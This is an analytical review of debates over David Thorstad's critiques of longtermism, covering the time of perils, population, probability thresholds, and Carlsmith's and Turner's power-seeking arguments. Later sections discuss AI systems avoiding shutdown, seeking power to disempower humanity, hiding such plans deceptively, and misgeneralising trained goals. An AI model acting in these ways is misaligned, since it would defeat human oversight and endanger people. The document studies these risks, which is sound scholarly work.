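Bentham's Bulldog shows that dividing an estimate this large by a hundred a few times can't overturn it, but he offers little argument for the percentages behind those divisions. He also says that any chance of infinite value makes the expected value of survival infinite. A commenter replied that every available action leaves some chance of infinite value, so by this reasoning every action is infinitely valuable and we can't tell which to choose. The commenter also thought that larger promised rewards often have lower expected payoffs, because their probability falls faster than their size grows. Bentham's Bulldog had already argued that if we have any doubt about such a pattern, the expected value is still enormous.

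Another commenter accepted that the reply might work but thought it changed the case for longtermism. The original case was that dangerous technology threatens a huge number of future people. The reply also requires longtermists to believe that the same technology could remove nearly all other risks, which the commenter thought would put off funders and anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming.

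### Will there be that many people?

Mathers (2025) asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether any leading longtermist had answered Thorstad on background risk and population. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied that the chance of very large populations is not tiny, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group clearly opposes this. He also thinks that today's low fertility can't last, because people who have more children will make up a growing share of later generations.

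Thorstad explained his opposing view on the bioethics podcast Bio(un)ethical, when Pierson and Gibert asked him in *#18 David Thorstad* how longtermists' population estimates differ from demographers'. He said that estimating population from how many people a place can support used to work, because populations grew until they ran short of food and land. Today, he said, people in richer countries have fewer children, with about 1.6 births per woman in the United States and 1.1 or 1.2 in South Korea and Japan. He argued that population now depends on how many children people want, and that nobody is trying to fill the available space.

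Selection could reverse the decline, but slowly. Suppose that 1% of people belong to groups that average 2.5 children per woman, that everyone else averages 1.66, and that all children follow their parents' pattern. The high-fertility groups would become a majority after about eleven generations, when the population had fallen to about a seventh of its present size. The population would return to its present size after roughly eight centuries. If many children left these groups, recovery would take longer or never happen. Greenblatt's point about fertility therefore gives a reason to doubt permanent decline, but the astronomical numbers depend on digital minds or space settlement.

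### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad answered Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog on 26 December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He says he has argued that claims such as the time of perils hypothesis are implausible to begin with and that nobody has given enough evidence for them. In what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, a longtermist answers neither point, gives the claim a modest probability without new evidence, and shows that this probability is enough to rescue longtermism.

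Thorstad objects that anyone can invent unlikely claims with enormous stakes. He calls this the naming game. Pascal's Wager recommends believing in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward, but there might also be a god who punishes believers, or one who punishes every believer not named Carol. Thorstad adds a "time of carols" hypothesis, in which all future people spend their lives tied up, listening to endless Christmas carols. He would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks the right response is to argue that the hypothesis is implausible, without inventing a pleasant future to balance it, and he wants longtermists to argue about the plausibility of the time of perils in the same way.

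He then splits the strong version of the time of perils hypothesis into four claims:

- Existential risk is now very high, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
- It will fall quickly within a few centuries.
- It will fall by four or five orders of magnitude.
- It will stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years.

Large estimates of the future's value also assume huge populations, high welfare and little chance of bad outcomes. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. Competing claims about the future can't all be true, so most of them must have very low probabilities.

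Mathers thought the endless carols were a poor comparison because they are one very specific future, whereas risk could fall and stay low in many different ways. He added that longtermists give arguments that risk is high today, while nobody argues for the carols. His main point was that people generally don't want humanity to die and may keep working to prevent it for millions of years, but few people will ever want endless carols.

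This last point is a reason to assign lasting safety a higher probability, though people who want to survive may still be unable to. The first point also weakens Thorstad's argument from competing claims. At most a hundred mutually exclusive futures can have a probability of 1% each, but "risk falls and stays low" covers a huge number of detailed futures, and its probability is the sum of theirs. A commenter called David T defended Thorstad by saying his point was that any specific claim about the far future starts with a trivial probability until someone gives evidence for it, not that bad futures cancel out good ones.

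### Did the two philosophers misread each other?

Thorstad wrote that Chappell's "primary argumentative move" was to assign nontrivial probabilities without substantial new evidence. Chappell called this a misrepresentation. He said he had been explaining how expected value works and had used 1% as an illustration for readers whose priors were close to his.

Chappell is mostly right about his own post. In it, he says that people may assign vanishingly low credence to a claim if they sincerely think it warranted. He does this himself with the promises of Pascal's muggers, imaginary strangers who offer astronomical rewards in return for your wallet. But he also writes that the time of perils hypothesis "can (and should)" shape our judgments of expected value, which assumes that its probability is not negligible. He gives no argument for that assumption, so Thorstad had some reason to ask for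 one.

Thorstad defended his paper by saying that his readers, academic philosophers, already know that uncertainty matters, and that referees would make him remove personal probabilities that his arguments didn't support. He called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive so that readers could decide for themselves how badly those arguments failed. Most of his academic readers find longtermist claims less plausible than he does. In a draft of "Three mistakes", he wrote that under many assumptions the value of reducing existential risk would be far from astronomical. A referee found this too weak, so he changed it to say that short-term projects would often be better.

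Mathers partly agreed with each of them. He first said that Thorstad obviously understood expected value, then reread the paper and conceded that it didn't clearly show this, which he suspected was due to carelessness. Later he said that Thorstad had good reason not to state his own probability for the hypothesis. But since the paper accepts expected value for the sake of argument, Mathers thought it would have been useful to tell readers that the objection succeeds only if the hypothesis is extremely improbable. He also doubted that most philosophers find the hypothesis absurd, and guessed that they would call it quite unlikely but have no idea how unlikely.

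Thorstad's concession in the 2022 thread about one-in-a-million chances supports Mathers's view of him. He knew about the problem and left it out of the paper, so Chappell's criticism of the paper is fair, but it doesn't show that Thorstad was confused.

### Who has to argue for a prior?

Agreeing on what each text means would do little to settle how likely lasting safety is. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that "all of the disagreement is about priors". He said that when he talks to effective altruists, they usually agree within an hour that there isn't much evidence for the time of perils or for existential risk from AI. He then calls the claims crazy, they call them plausible, and neither side has further reasons to offer.

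Chappell thinks Thorstad is "stacking the deck" by treating his own low priors as the default and demanding extensive argument from anyone who disagrees. He finds Thorstad's confidence about future technology just as implausible as Thorstad finds the time of perils, and thinks whoever wants to change someone's mind has to supply the argument. He also objects to withholding a probability, because in practice this gives the hypothesis zero weight. Thorstad said on the podcast that he avoids such forecasts because they would be mostly noise and his community's biases, and people would take them too seriously.

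The burden of proof matters less once we know which probabilities would change the answer. If the danger lasts two centuries and later risk is 0.01%, the time of perils contributes as much value as the constant-risk model once its probability reaches about one in 1,600. If later risk is one in a million, the threshold falls to about one in 160,000. Thorstad's prior of less than one in a million is below both thresholds, unless later centuries are also far more valuable than ours. Mathers is far from sure that an ultra-low probability is wrong, but would probably side with Chappell against a probability below one in 10,000.

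Both sides also have reasons beyond their priors. Chappell relies on Shulman's case for lasting safety. Thorstad pointed out on the podcast that pessimists blame today's risk on powerful technology and expect technology to keep growing, so they need to explain why risk will fall sharply while its main cause gets stronger.

### Plausible futures may be hard to make likelier

The forum user Vasco Grilo, replying to Greenblatt in Mathers's thread, raised a different problem, which is that a vast future may be plausible even if we can't make it more likely. Grilo knew of no model showing how reducing near-term extinction risk raises the chance of reaching lasting safety. He argued that the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026, which is much easier than postponing it until people have settled the universe.

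He gave an extreme example of this in a later exchange with Chappell. Suppose ten billion people face a 10% risk of extinction over the next ten years and almost none afterwards. If a project removed the whole ten-year risk but only delayed extinction by one second, it would add just 317 years of human life in total. Chappell answered that the expected value is high because of other possibilities, in which the delay is much longer.

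Grilo replied that people often assign weights to models without considering the stakes, and so give extreme models far too much weight. He imagined asking seven-year-olds for the exponent that describes how gravity weakens with distance. If three-fifths of them gave the correct answer, −2, a fifth said −20 and a fifth said −200, the average would be about −45. Chappell said this resembled his own way of dismissing Pascal's muggers, but that he found the stakes of existential risk much more credible. He did not argue the point further.

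Thorstad's table shows how much Grilo's point could matter. The model assumes that a world saved by a project has the same prospects as any other world that survives the century. At a later risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth 160v if projects mostly save worlds that face two dangerous centuries, but only 3v if those worlds face twenty. The longtermist case therefore depends on the credence that a project leads to lasting safety, which may be much lower than the credence that lasting safety is possible.

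### How many zeroes can longtermists lose?

Thorstad's broader reply is that small concessions together weaken the case for longtermism. In his book manuscript *Beyond Longtermism*, he uses many separate objections to remove orders of magnitude from longtermist value estimates, a strategy he calls shedding zeroes. The case may survive any one objection, but he doubts that it can survive them all.

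Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that whenever he presents a paper, someone asks whether they could accept his point and still be a longtermist. He had to rewrite part of one paper's section on demographics because people told him he should be uncertain about demography. Someone who responds this way might accept a one in 10⁸ chance of a huge future population, which cuts the expected value of longtermist projects by eight orders of magnitude, and then a one in 10⁹ chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true, which cuts it by nine more. If those projects started out 10¹⁵ times better than the alternatives, they would end up a hundred times worse.

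Most longtermists would reject discounts that steep. To illustrate with figures that come from neither side, if each concession leaves a 1% chance, an advantage of 10¹⁵ is still tenfold after seven concessions but becomes a disadvantage after the eighth. If each leaves a 10% chance, the advantage is still a thousandfold after twelve. Thorstad doubts that longtermists can use the gambit a dozen times, but whether they can depends on how much each use reduces the advantage.

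Multiplying the discounts is also correct only if the conditions are independent. Suppose a vast future requires that risk fall soon, fall far and stay low, and that the population grow enormously. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 10⁻⁸, which reduces an advantage of 10¹⁵ to 10⁷.

Suppose that all four conditions depend on aligned AI, which has a 2% chance of arriving. If it arrives, each condition has a separate 50% chance of being met. Without it, none of them has any real chance. Each condition still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now 2% × 1/16, or about one in 800. The advantage falls only to about 10¹², more than a hundred thousand times what multiplying the four 1% chances would give. To reduce the advantage by the right amount, Thorstad has to ask how likely each condition is to be met if the earlier ones are.

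Dependence can also count against longtermists. If the AI that could make humanity safe is also the greatest danger, the worlds most likely to develop it may be less likely to survive. A starting estimate that averages over small and large futures is also already orders of magnitude lower than one for large futures alone, so discounting it again for the chance of a small future risks double counting.

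Thorstad's argument is stronger when it rests on doubts about moral theory, because those doubts are largely independent of facts about AI or population. Three days after replying to "Three mistakes", Bentham's Bulldog argued that people who are unsure whether fanaticism is correct should mostly act like fanatics. Thorstad answered that using the gambit twice in a week is "how you go bankrupt". He also argues that longtermists who want to override other moral duties must show that their projects are much better than the alternatives, so their estimates of value can lose fewer zeroes before their case fails.

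People who reject fanaticism may ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad cites thresholds of around 10⁻⁵ from Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. They argue that acting on such chances isn't fanatical, since people wear seat belts to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death.

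Thorstad replies that the chance of achieving an astronomically valuable future is much smaller, because the time of perils hypothesis and other claims must also be true. If those claims had a joint probability of 1%, the chance would be 10⁻⁷, which is below Borel's threshold but far above Monton's. It would fall below Monton's only if their joint probability were less than one in twenty billion. In Bentham's Bulldog's example, a cut of one part in 10²⁰ and a 0.01% credence in the vast future give a 10⁻²⁴ chance of making the difference, which is below all three thresholds.

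## Which of his arguments have researchers answered, and which have they left alone?

In May 2025, Mathers asked whether anyone had answered Thorstad. He knew about the arguments in forum comments and wanted a more formal reply from a leading organisation or a prominent longtermist. By then, 80,000 Hours had put nearly all its effort into AI risk, partly for longtermist reasons. Mathers praised the Global Priorities Institute for employing a harsh critic of its best-known theory, but saw little point in asking for criticism and then ignoring it. Elsewhere he called the neglect disturbing, although he thinks Thorstad pushes points in his own favour a bit far.

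Several people in the thread pointed to existing work. Greenblatt linked Shulman's comment on lasting safety, and another reader linked a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities of models of future risk and population. The economist Philip Trammell, who knows Thorstad well, thinks that every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism was refuted before Thorstad wrote it. His main example was the paper on the scope of longtermism.

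### Asteroids and the scope of longtermism

Thorstad gives three reasons to think that the best option rarely does most of its good in the long-term future. Riley Harris's *Summary* explains them in plain terms:

- **Rapid diminution:** the effects of most actions soon fade.
- **Washing out:** we can't predict the lasting effects well enough for the good ones to outweigh the bad ones in expectation.
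- **Option unawareness:** an excellent long-term option may exist without our recognising it.

Thorstad notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Trammell had told him that this doesn't show the bombings' effect on population faded, because each city's population might permanently lag ten years behind where it would otherwise have been.

Thorstad grants that longtermism held in at least one case, when the US Congress funded the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit Earth. Trammell thinks this leaves Thorstad with no answer to Greaves and MacAskill's "The case for strong longtermism". They argue that a donation to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which support asteroid monitoring, does more than twice as much good in the long term as the same donation to GiveWell's top charity does in the short term. GiveWell evaluates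 charities, mostly in global health.

Suppose that a dollar to GiveWell's top charity does 1 unit of short-term good, that no other donation does more in the short term, and that a dollar to asteroid monitoring does 2.5 units of long-term good. The best use of the dollar must then do at least 2.5 units of total good. At most 1 unit can be short-term, so at least 1.5 units, more than half, are long-term. This use of the dollar also meets the stricter test in Thorstad's talk *The scope of longtermism*, where he calls an option "swamping" if its expected long-term impact exceeds the best short-term impact of any alternative. If these assumptions are true, every decision about where to give a dollar falls within the scope of longtermism.

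Trammell argues that none of Thorstad's three reasons undermines these premises. Evidence that wars and inventions leave few lasting traces doesn't show that asteroid monitoring is useless. Forecasters have a mixed record on social change over more than twenty years, but not on asteroids. The donor also already knows about the option.

The forum user titotal replied that Thorstad treats asteroid monitoring as a special case and aims his objections at causes such as AI risk. Trammell answered that this special case is an option in every decision about where to donate. Karthik Tadepalli asked why longtermists don't give their money to asteroid monitoring, and complained that they were using an easily defended cause to protect a much more doubtful one. Trammell said most longtermists think other projects are even better, and that Greaves and MacAskill chose asteroids because the benefits are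 easier to estimate.

Neither titotal nor Tadepalli attacked any of the argument's premises. As the example shows, the argument works even if asteroid monitoring isn't the best option. But Tadepalli was right that the argument doesn't support AI work. Trammell agreed that he was defending only the claim that others had already rebutted Thorstad's paper, not AI work or longtermism.

David T attacked the premise that asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good. He argued that if AI is as dangerous as many longtermists think, the telescopes may matter for only a few decades before AI either destroys humanity or makes human astronomers irrelevant. He also argued that asteroid monitoring may already have enough money. Trammell called these arguments "perfectly reasonable", but said he couldn't find them, or any others against the two premises, in Thorstad's paper.

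Thorstad makes such an argument in another paper, "High risk, low reward." Suppose that asteroid monitoring does a thousand times as much good as GiveWell's top charity if extinction risk is 0.01% per century. In the constant-risk model, surviving this century is worth 10,000v at that risk but only 5v if the risk is 20%. At 20%, the same donation does half as much good as GiveWell's charity, so the premise fails. Trammell is therefore right about the scope paper for unrestricted donations, but his broader verdict depends on whether anyone has refuted "High risk, low reward" too. His argument also doesn't cover decisions in which asteroid monitoring isn't an option, such as a health ministry's choice between two vaccines.

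### Why there are so few formal replies

Trammell says he emailed Thorstad an objection to the time of perils paper in November 2024 and followed up in February. Thorstad replied only that he had been too busy to consider it. Trammell did not say in the thread what the objection was, so it can't yet count as a public answer.

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested that the standard reply was Christian Tarsney's "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism", which predates Thorstad's posts. Tarsney allows for uncertainty about how the population will grow and how much we can affect the chance of extinction. He concludes that longtermism does well if we maximise expected value and accept tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Otherwise, the case for it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious. JWS added that Tarsney relies heavily on the possibility of settling other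 star systems.

Dung was working from memory and accepted that Tarsney's paper doesn't really refute Thorstad's arguments. The paper supports Chappell's later point about averaging over models, but Thorstad could accept Tarsney's conclusion and still argue that the empirical claims are too improbable.

JWS knew of no major reply to Thorstad's work and thought longtermism had lost momentum. Only three of the top twenty posts under the forum's longtermism tag were from the previous three years. JWS blamed the loss of momentum on longtermism's hostile reception outside effective altruism in 2022 and on the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors.

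Trammell thought FTX was only a small part of the explanation. He said that at first, people who knew the existing arguments saw little in Thorstad's work that needed an answer. By the time some novel arguments had appeared and a reply was clearly worthwhile, he said, the few philosophers who had developed the case for longtermism had mostly moved on to AI, because it was progressing faster than they had expected. This is more modest than his opening claim, and it makes the silence poor evidence that longtermists have a good answer.

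### Should pessimists about alignment give up?

Many people who work on AI risk expect aligned AI to end the time of perils but are very pessimistic about achieving alignment. JWS also asked why longtermists who hold both views don't leave the field and donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, and suspected that some had adopted the time of perils hypothesis to justify work they already favoured.

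In the constant-risk model, pessimism reduces the value of survival because survivors keep facing the same danger. But suppose aligned AI would also make humanity safe, leading to a future worth 10,000v. Raising the chance of aligning AI by one percentage point is then worth 100v, whether the chance starts at 5% or 50%. Pessimists therefore have a reason to leave only if they also doubt that their work can change the odds.

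This answer still assumes that aligned AI would bring lasting safety. JWS wanted organisations to publish the models behind such claims, including how long they expect the danger to last and how much a given policy would reduce it. Nobody in the thread supplied such a model. JWS accepted that the challenge doesn't apply to people who aren't impartial longtermists, such as those who work on AI mainly to protect people alive today.

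### Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Thorstad's series "Exaggerating the risks" includes three posts about AI, all on Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith breaks the danger into six claims about events by 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith (2021), *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, includes comments from Thorstad and other reviewers and summarizes the reviewers' probabilities.

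| Claim | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 30% |
| They disempower all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% |
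| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's total is about 230,000 times Thorstad's. The third claim accounts for a factor of 400 of the difference, and the fifth for a factor of 80. They hardly disagree about whether the technology is possible or whether losing control of it would be terrible. Thorstad now avoids such forecasts, but these numbers show how much of his confidence about AI depended on alignment being easy.

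Thorstad asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find certain things, such as power, useful. In a later forum exchange with another critic, Carlsmith conceded that this was one of the weakest parts of his report. He now thinks there is no very clean argument that AI will seek power when taking over would be difficult, only a list of problems that get more worrying as takeover gets easier. He still thinks something like the original argument applies to AI that could take over very easily in many different ways.

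### Would AI agents want that much power?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad develops his objection in full. He separates the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that they will pursue power. For example, money would help him achieve his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He says predicting catastrophe requires the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

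Carlsmith replies to this kind of objection that people seek power when it is easy to get. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This explains why ordinary human restraint may not predict what a much more capable agent would do. His reply doesn't address the bank example, where Thorstad's reason for holding back is moral.

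Thorstad also asks for more than Carlsmith's argument needs, because Carlsmith claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power. If developers deployed a thousand systems and each had an independent 0.1% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. Whether it succeeded would depend on the other systems, which is why Shulman expects well-behaved AI to contain it.

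Thorstad's main formal target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define an agent's power in a state s as

Power(s) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the value of the best plan starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E averages over the rewards the agent might have. An agent therefore has more power in states where it can do better, on average, across the goals it might have. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have more power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

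For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign four different rewards to these states at random, the best one lies outside shutdown three times out of four, so most such agents would avoid being shut down.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity, since an agent might, for example, want to stay on to save whales. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense, but Thorstad says they offer little argument for this.

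He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. With nine such states and three outside, the best reward would be in Dreamland three times out of four. The theorem's reasoning then suggests that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland and stay there forever. If that is right, engineers could easily make AI safe by adding such a network. If a sensible agent would instead treat all nine states as much the same, we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

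His last objection is that we can learn little from shuffled rewards about the goals an agent will actually acquire. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street more than robbing her, and it isn't luck that he doesn't have the opposite values. Training likewise makes some goals far more likely than others. This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour from the theorem alone, but it doesn't show which goals training produces.

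Thorstad's evidence on that question is weaker. He accepts that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, and that a goal learned in training can lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring chests. He thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people want. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. But a model can understand human values without acting on them. Thorstad himself notes that an agent planning to disempower humanity would have reason to hide its plan, so a capable deceptive model would give the same answer.

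Turner and colleagues are not known to have replied. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting behaviour, partly because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

Commenting on Thorstad's 2024 blog update, Hallgren agreed that the early power-seeking arguments weren't fully right but said that Thorstad had ignored later work on how evolution might favour selfish AI. Thorstad replied that this was a different argument and would need a separate paper. Hallgren also proposed a definition of power-seeking from biology that would apply to almost every living system. Thorstad answered that such a broad definition makes power-seeking easy to prove but doesn't establish anything about catastrophe,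 and Hallgren largely agreed.

The nine posts on biological risk in "Exaggerating the risks" have drawn less attention, and nobody in Mathers's thread discussed them. Thorstad had suggested biological risk as a topic for one of the forum's debate weeks in December 2024, and the organiser, Toby Tremlett, liked the idea.

### The singularity hypothesis

Thorstad's paper on self-improving AI has drawn more replies from AI-risk writers. The singularity hypothesis is that AI will learn to improve itself, get smarter at an accelerating rate, and soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind it "implausible", but in the accepted version he calls them "undersupported".

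He argues that such a dramatic claim needs strong evidence and that several things could slow progress. Good ideas get harder to find. According to Harris's *Summary* of the paper, the industry kept computer chips improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing its spending, while research productivity fell eighteenfold by one estimate. A single component that can't be improved quickly could delay everything else, and energy and the laws of physics impose further limits. Better hardware also brings less than proportional gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold in fifty years, while the intelligence of computers grew by a smaller factor.

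Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, replied that standard economic models predict accelerating growth if AI can replace most human labour and we can keep adding more AI, even when ideas get harder to find. Thorstad said he had never treated diminishing returns as decisive, only as one of five reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis. He thought the leading arguments for it were too weak to overcome those reasons.

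A simple example shows Sevilla's point. Suppose each doubling of AI capability needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research AI can do. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, capability would double without limit within four years, unless something else intervened. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research, each takes 25% longer than the last, and ten doublings take 33 years. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only in the second. A commenter under Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* pointed out that Thorstad wrongly says in one of his blog posts that progress must slow when ideas get harder to find, but added that the paper avoids this mistake.

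Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) give the fullest reply in *Rebooting the singularity*, which answers recent philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis. They offer their own growth model, assuming that the amount of AI research grows in proportion to effective computing power, meaning hardware adjusted for better software. A commenter objected that a thousand copies of one AI would share the same blind spots and would not be worth a thousand different researchers. The reply was that copies can retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates.

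This assumption can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. In the example where each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, progress slows if a doubling of capability yields only 1.4 times as much useful research instead of twice as much. The commenter also found errors in the paper's figures for r, which measures how much progress research effort produces. In the simple model, progress accelerates if r is above 1. One corrected 90% range for r runs from 0.82 to 2.42. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes about a sixth longer than the last, and at the top it takes about a third less time. The data are therefore compatible with both Thorstad's view and his critics'.

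Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider almost as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. The notes to Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a 2025 podcast interview, describe people as "backpedaling" to weaker versions when challenged. This is a fair complaint about anyone who still uses the strong version to argue for AI risk. But people who give up the strong version can still have good reason to worry, because AI might not need to be a thousand times smarter than humans to overpower them.

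Cotton-Barratt proposed a version based on economic growth, in which the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, or about 26% a year. A day later, Thorstad told Sevilla that his paper was about technology rather than economics, and that fast growth at a constant rate is not accelerating growth. The distinction is correct, but going from today's rate of about 3% to 26% would be a huge acceleration. Harris made a more useful objection, that AI could do most economically valuable work without being able to overpower humanity.

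Thorstad also called it "deeply misleading" to say that accelerating growth has been normal for most of history. Greenblatt replied that Thorstad accepts that growth was once far slower than today, which sounds like acceleration. Greenblatt is right about the long run, though past acceleration doesn't show that growth will speed up again.

Other critics in the thread thought Thorstad overstated the obstacles. The commenter calebp argued that developers can often get around a shortage of one resource by using more of another, for example by using computing power to generate training data. RobertM noted that AI had already far surpassed people at chess and Go despite any bottlenecks, and asked what evidence would change Thorstad's mind. Thorstad answered neither of them in the thread.

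AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them, so the first step of the hypothesis is no longer speculative. This makes Thorstad's historical evidence less relevant, since it comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. But AI's role in research doesn't show that the acceleration will last. Under Kruus's summary, a defender of the paper said that a short burst of acceleration would be more like the growth of the human population since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. A commenter replied that a few days would be enough if humans were no longer the smartest agents in the world afterward.
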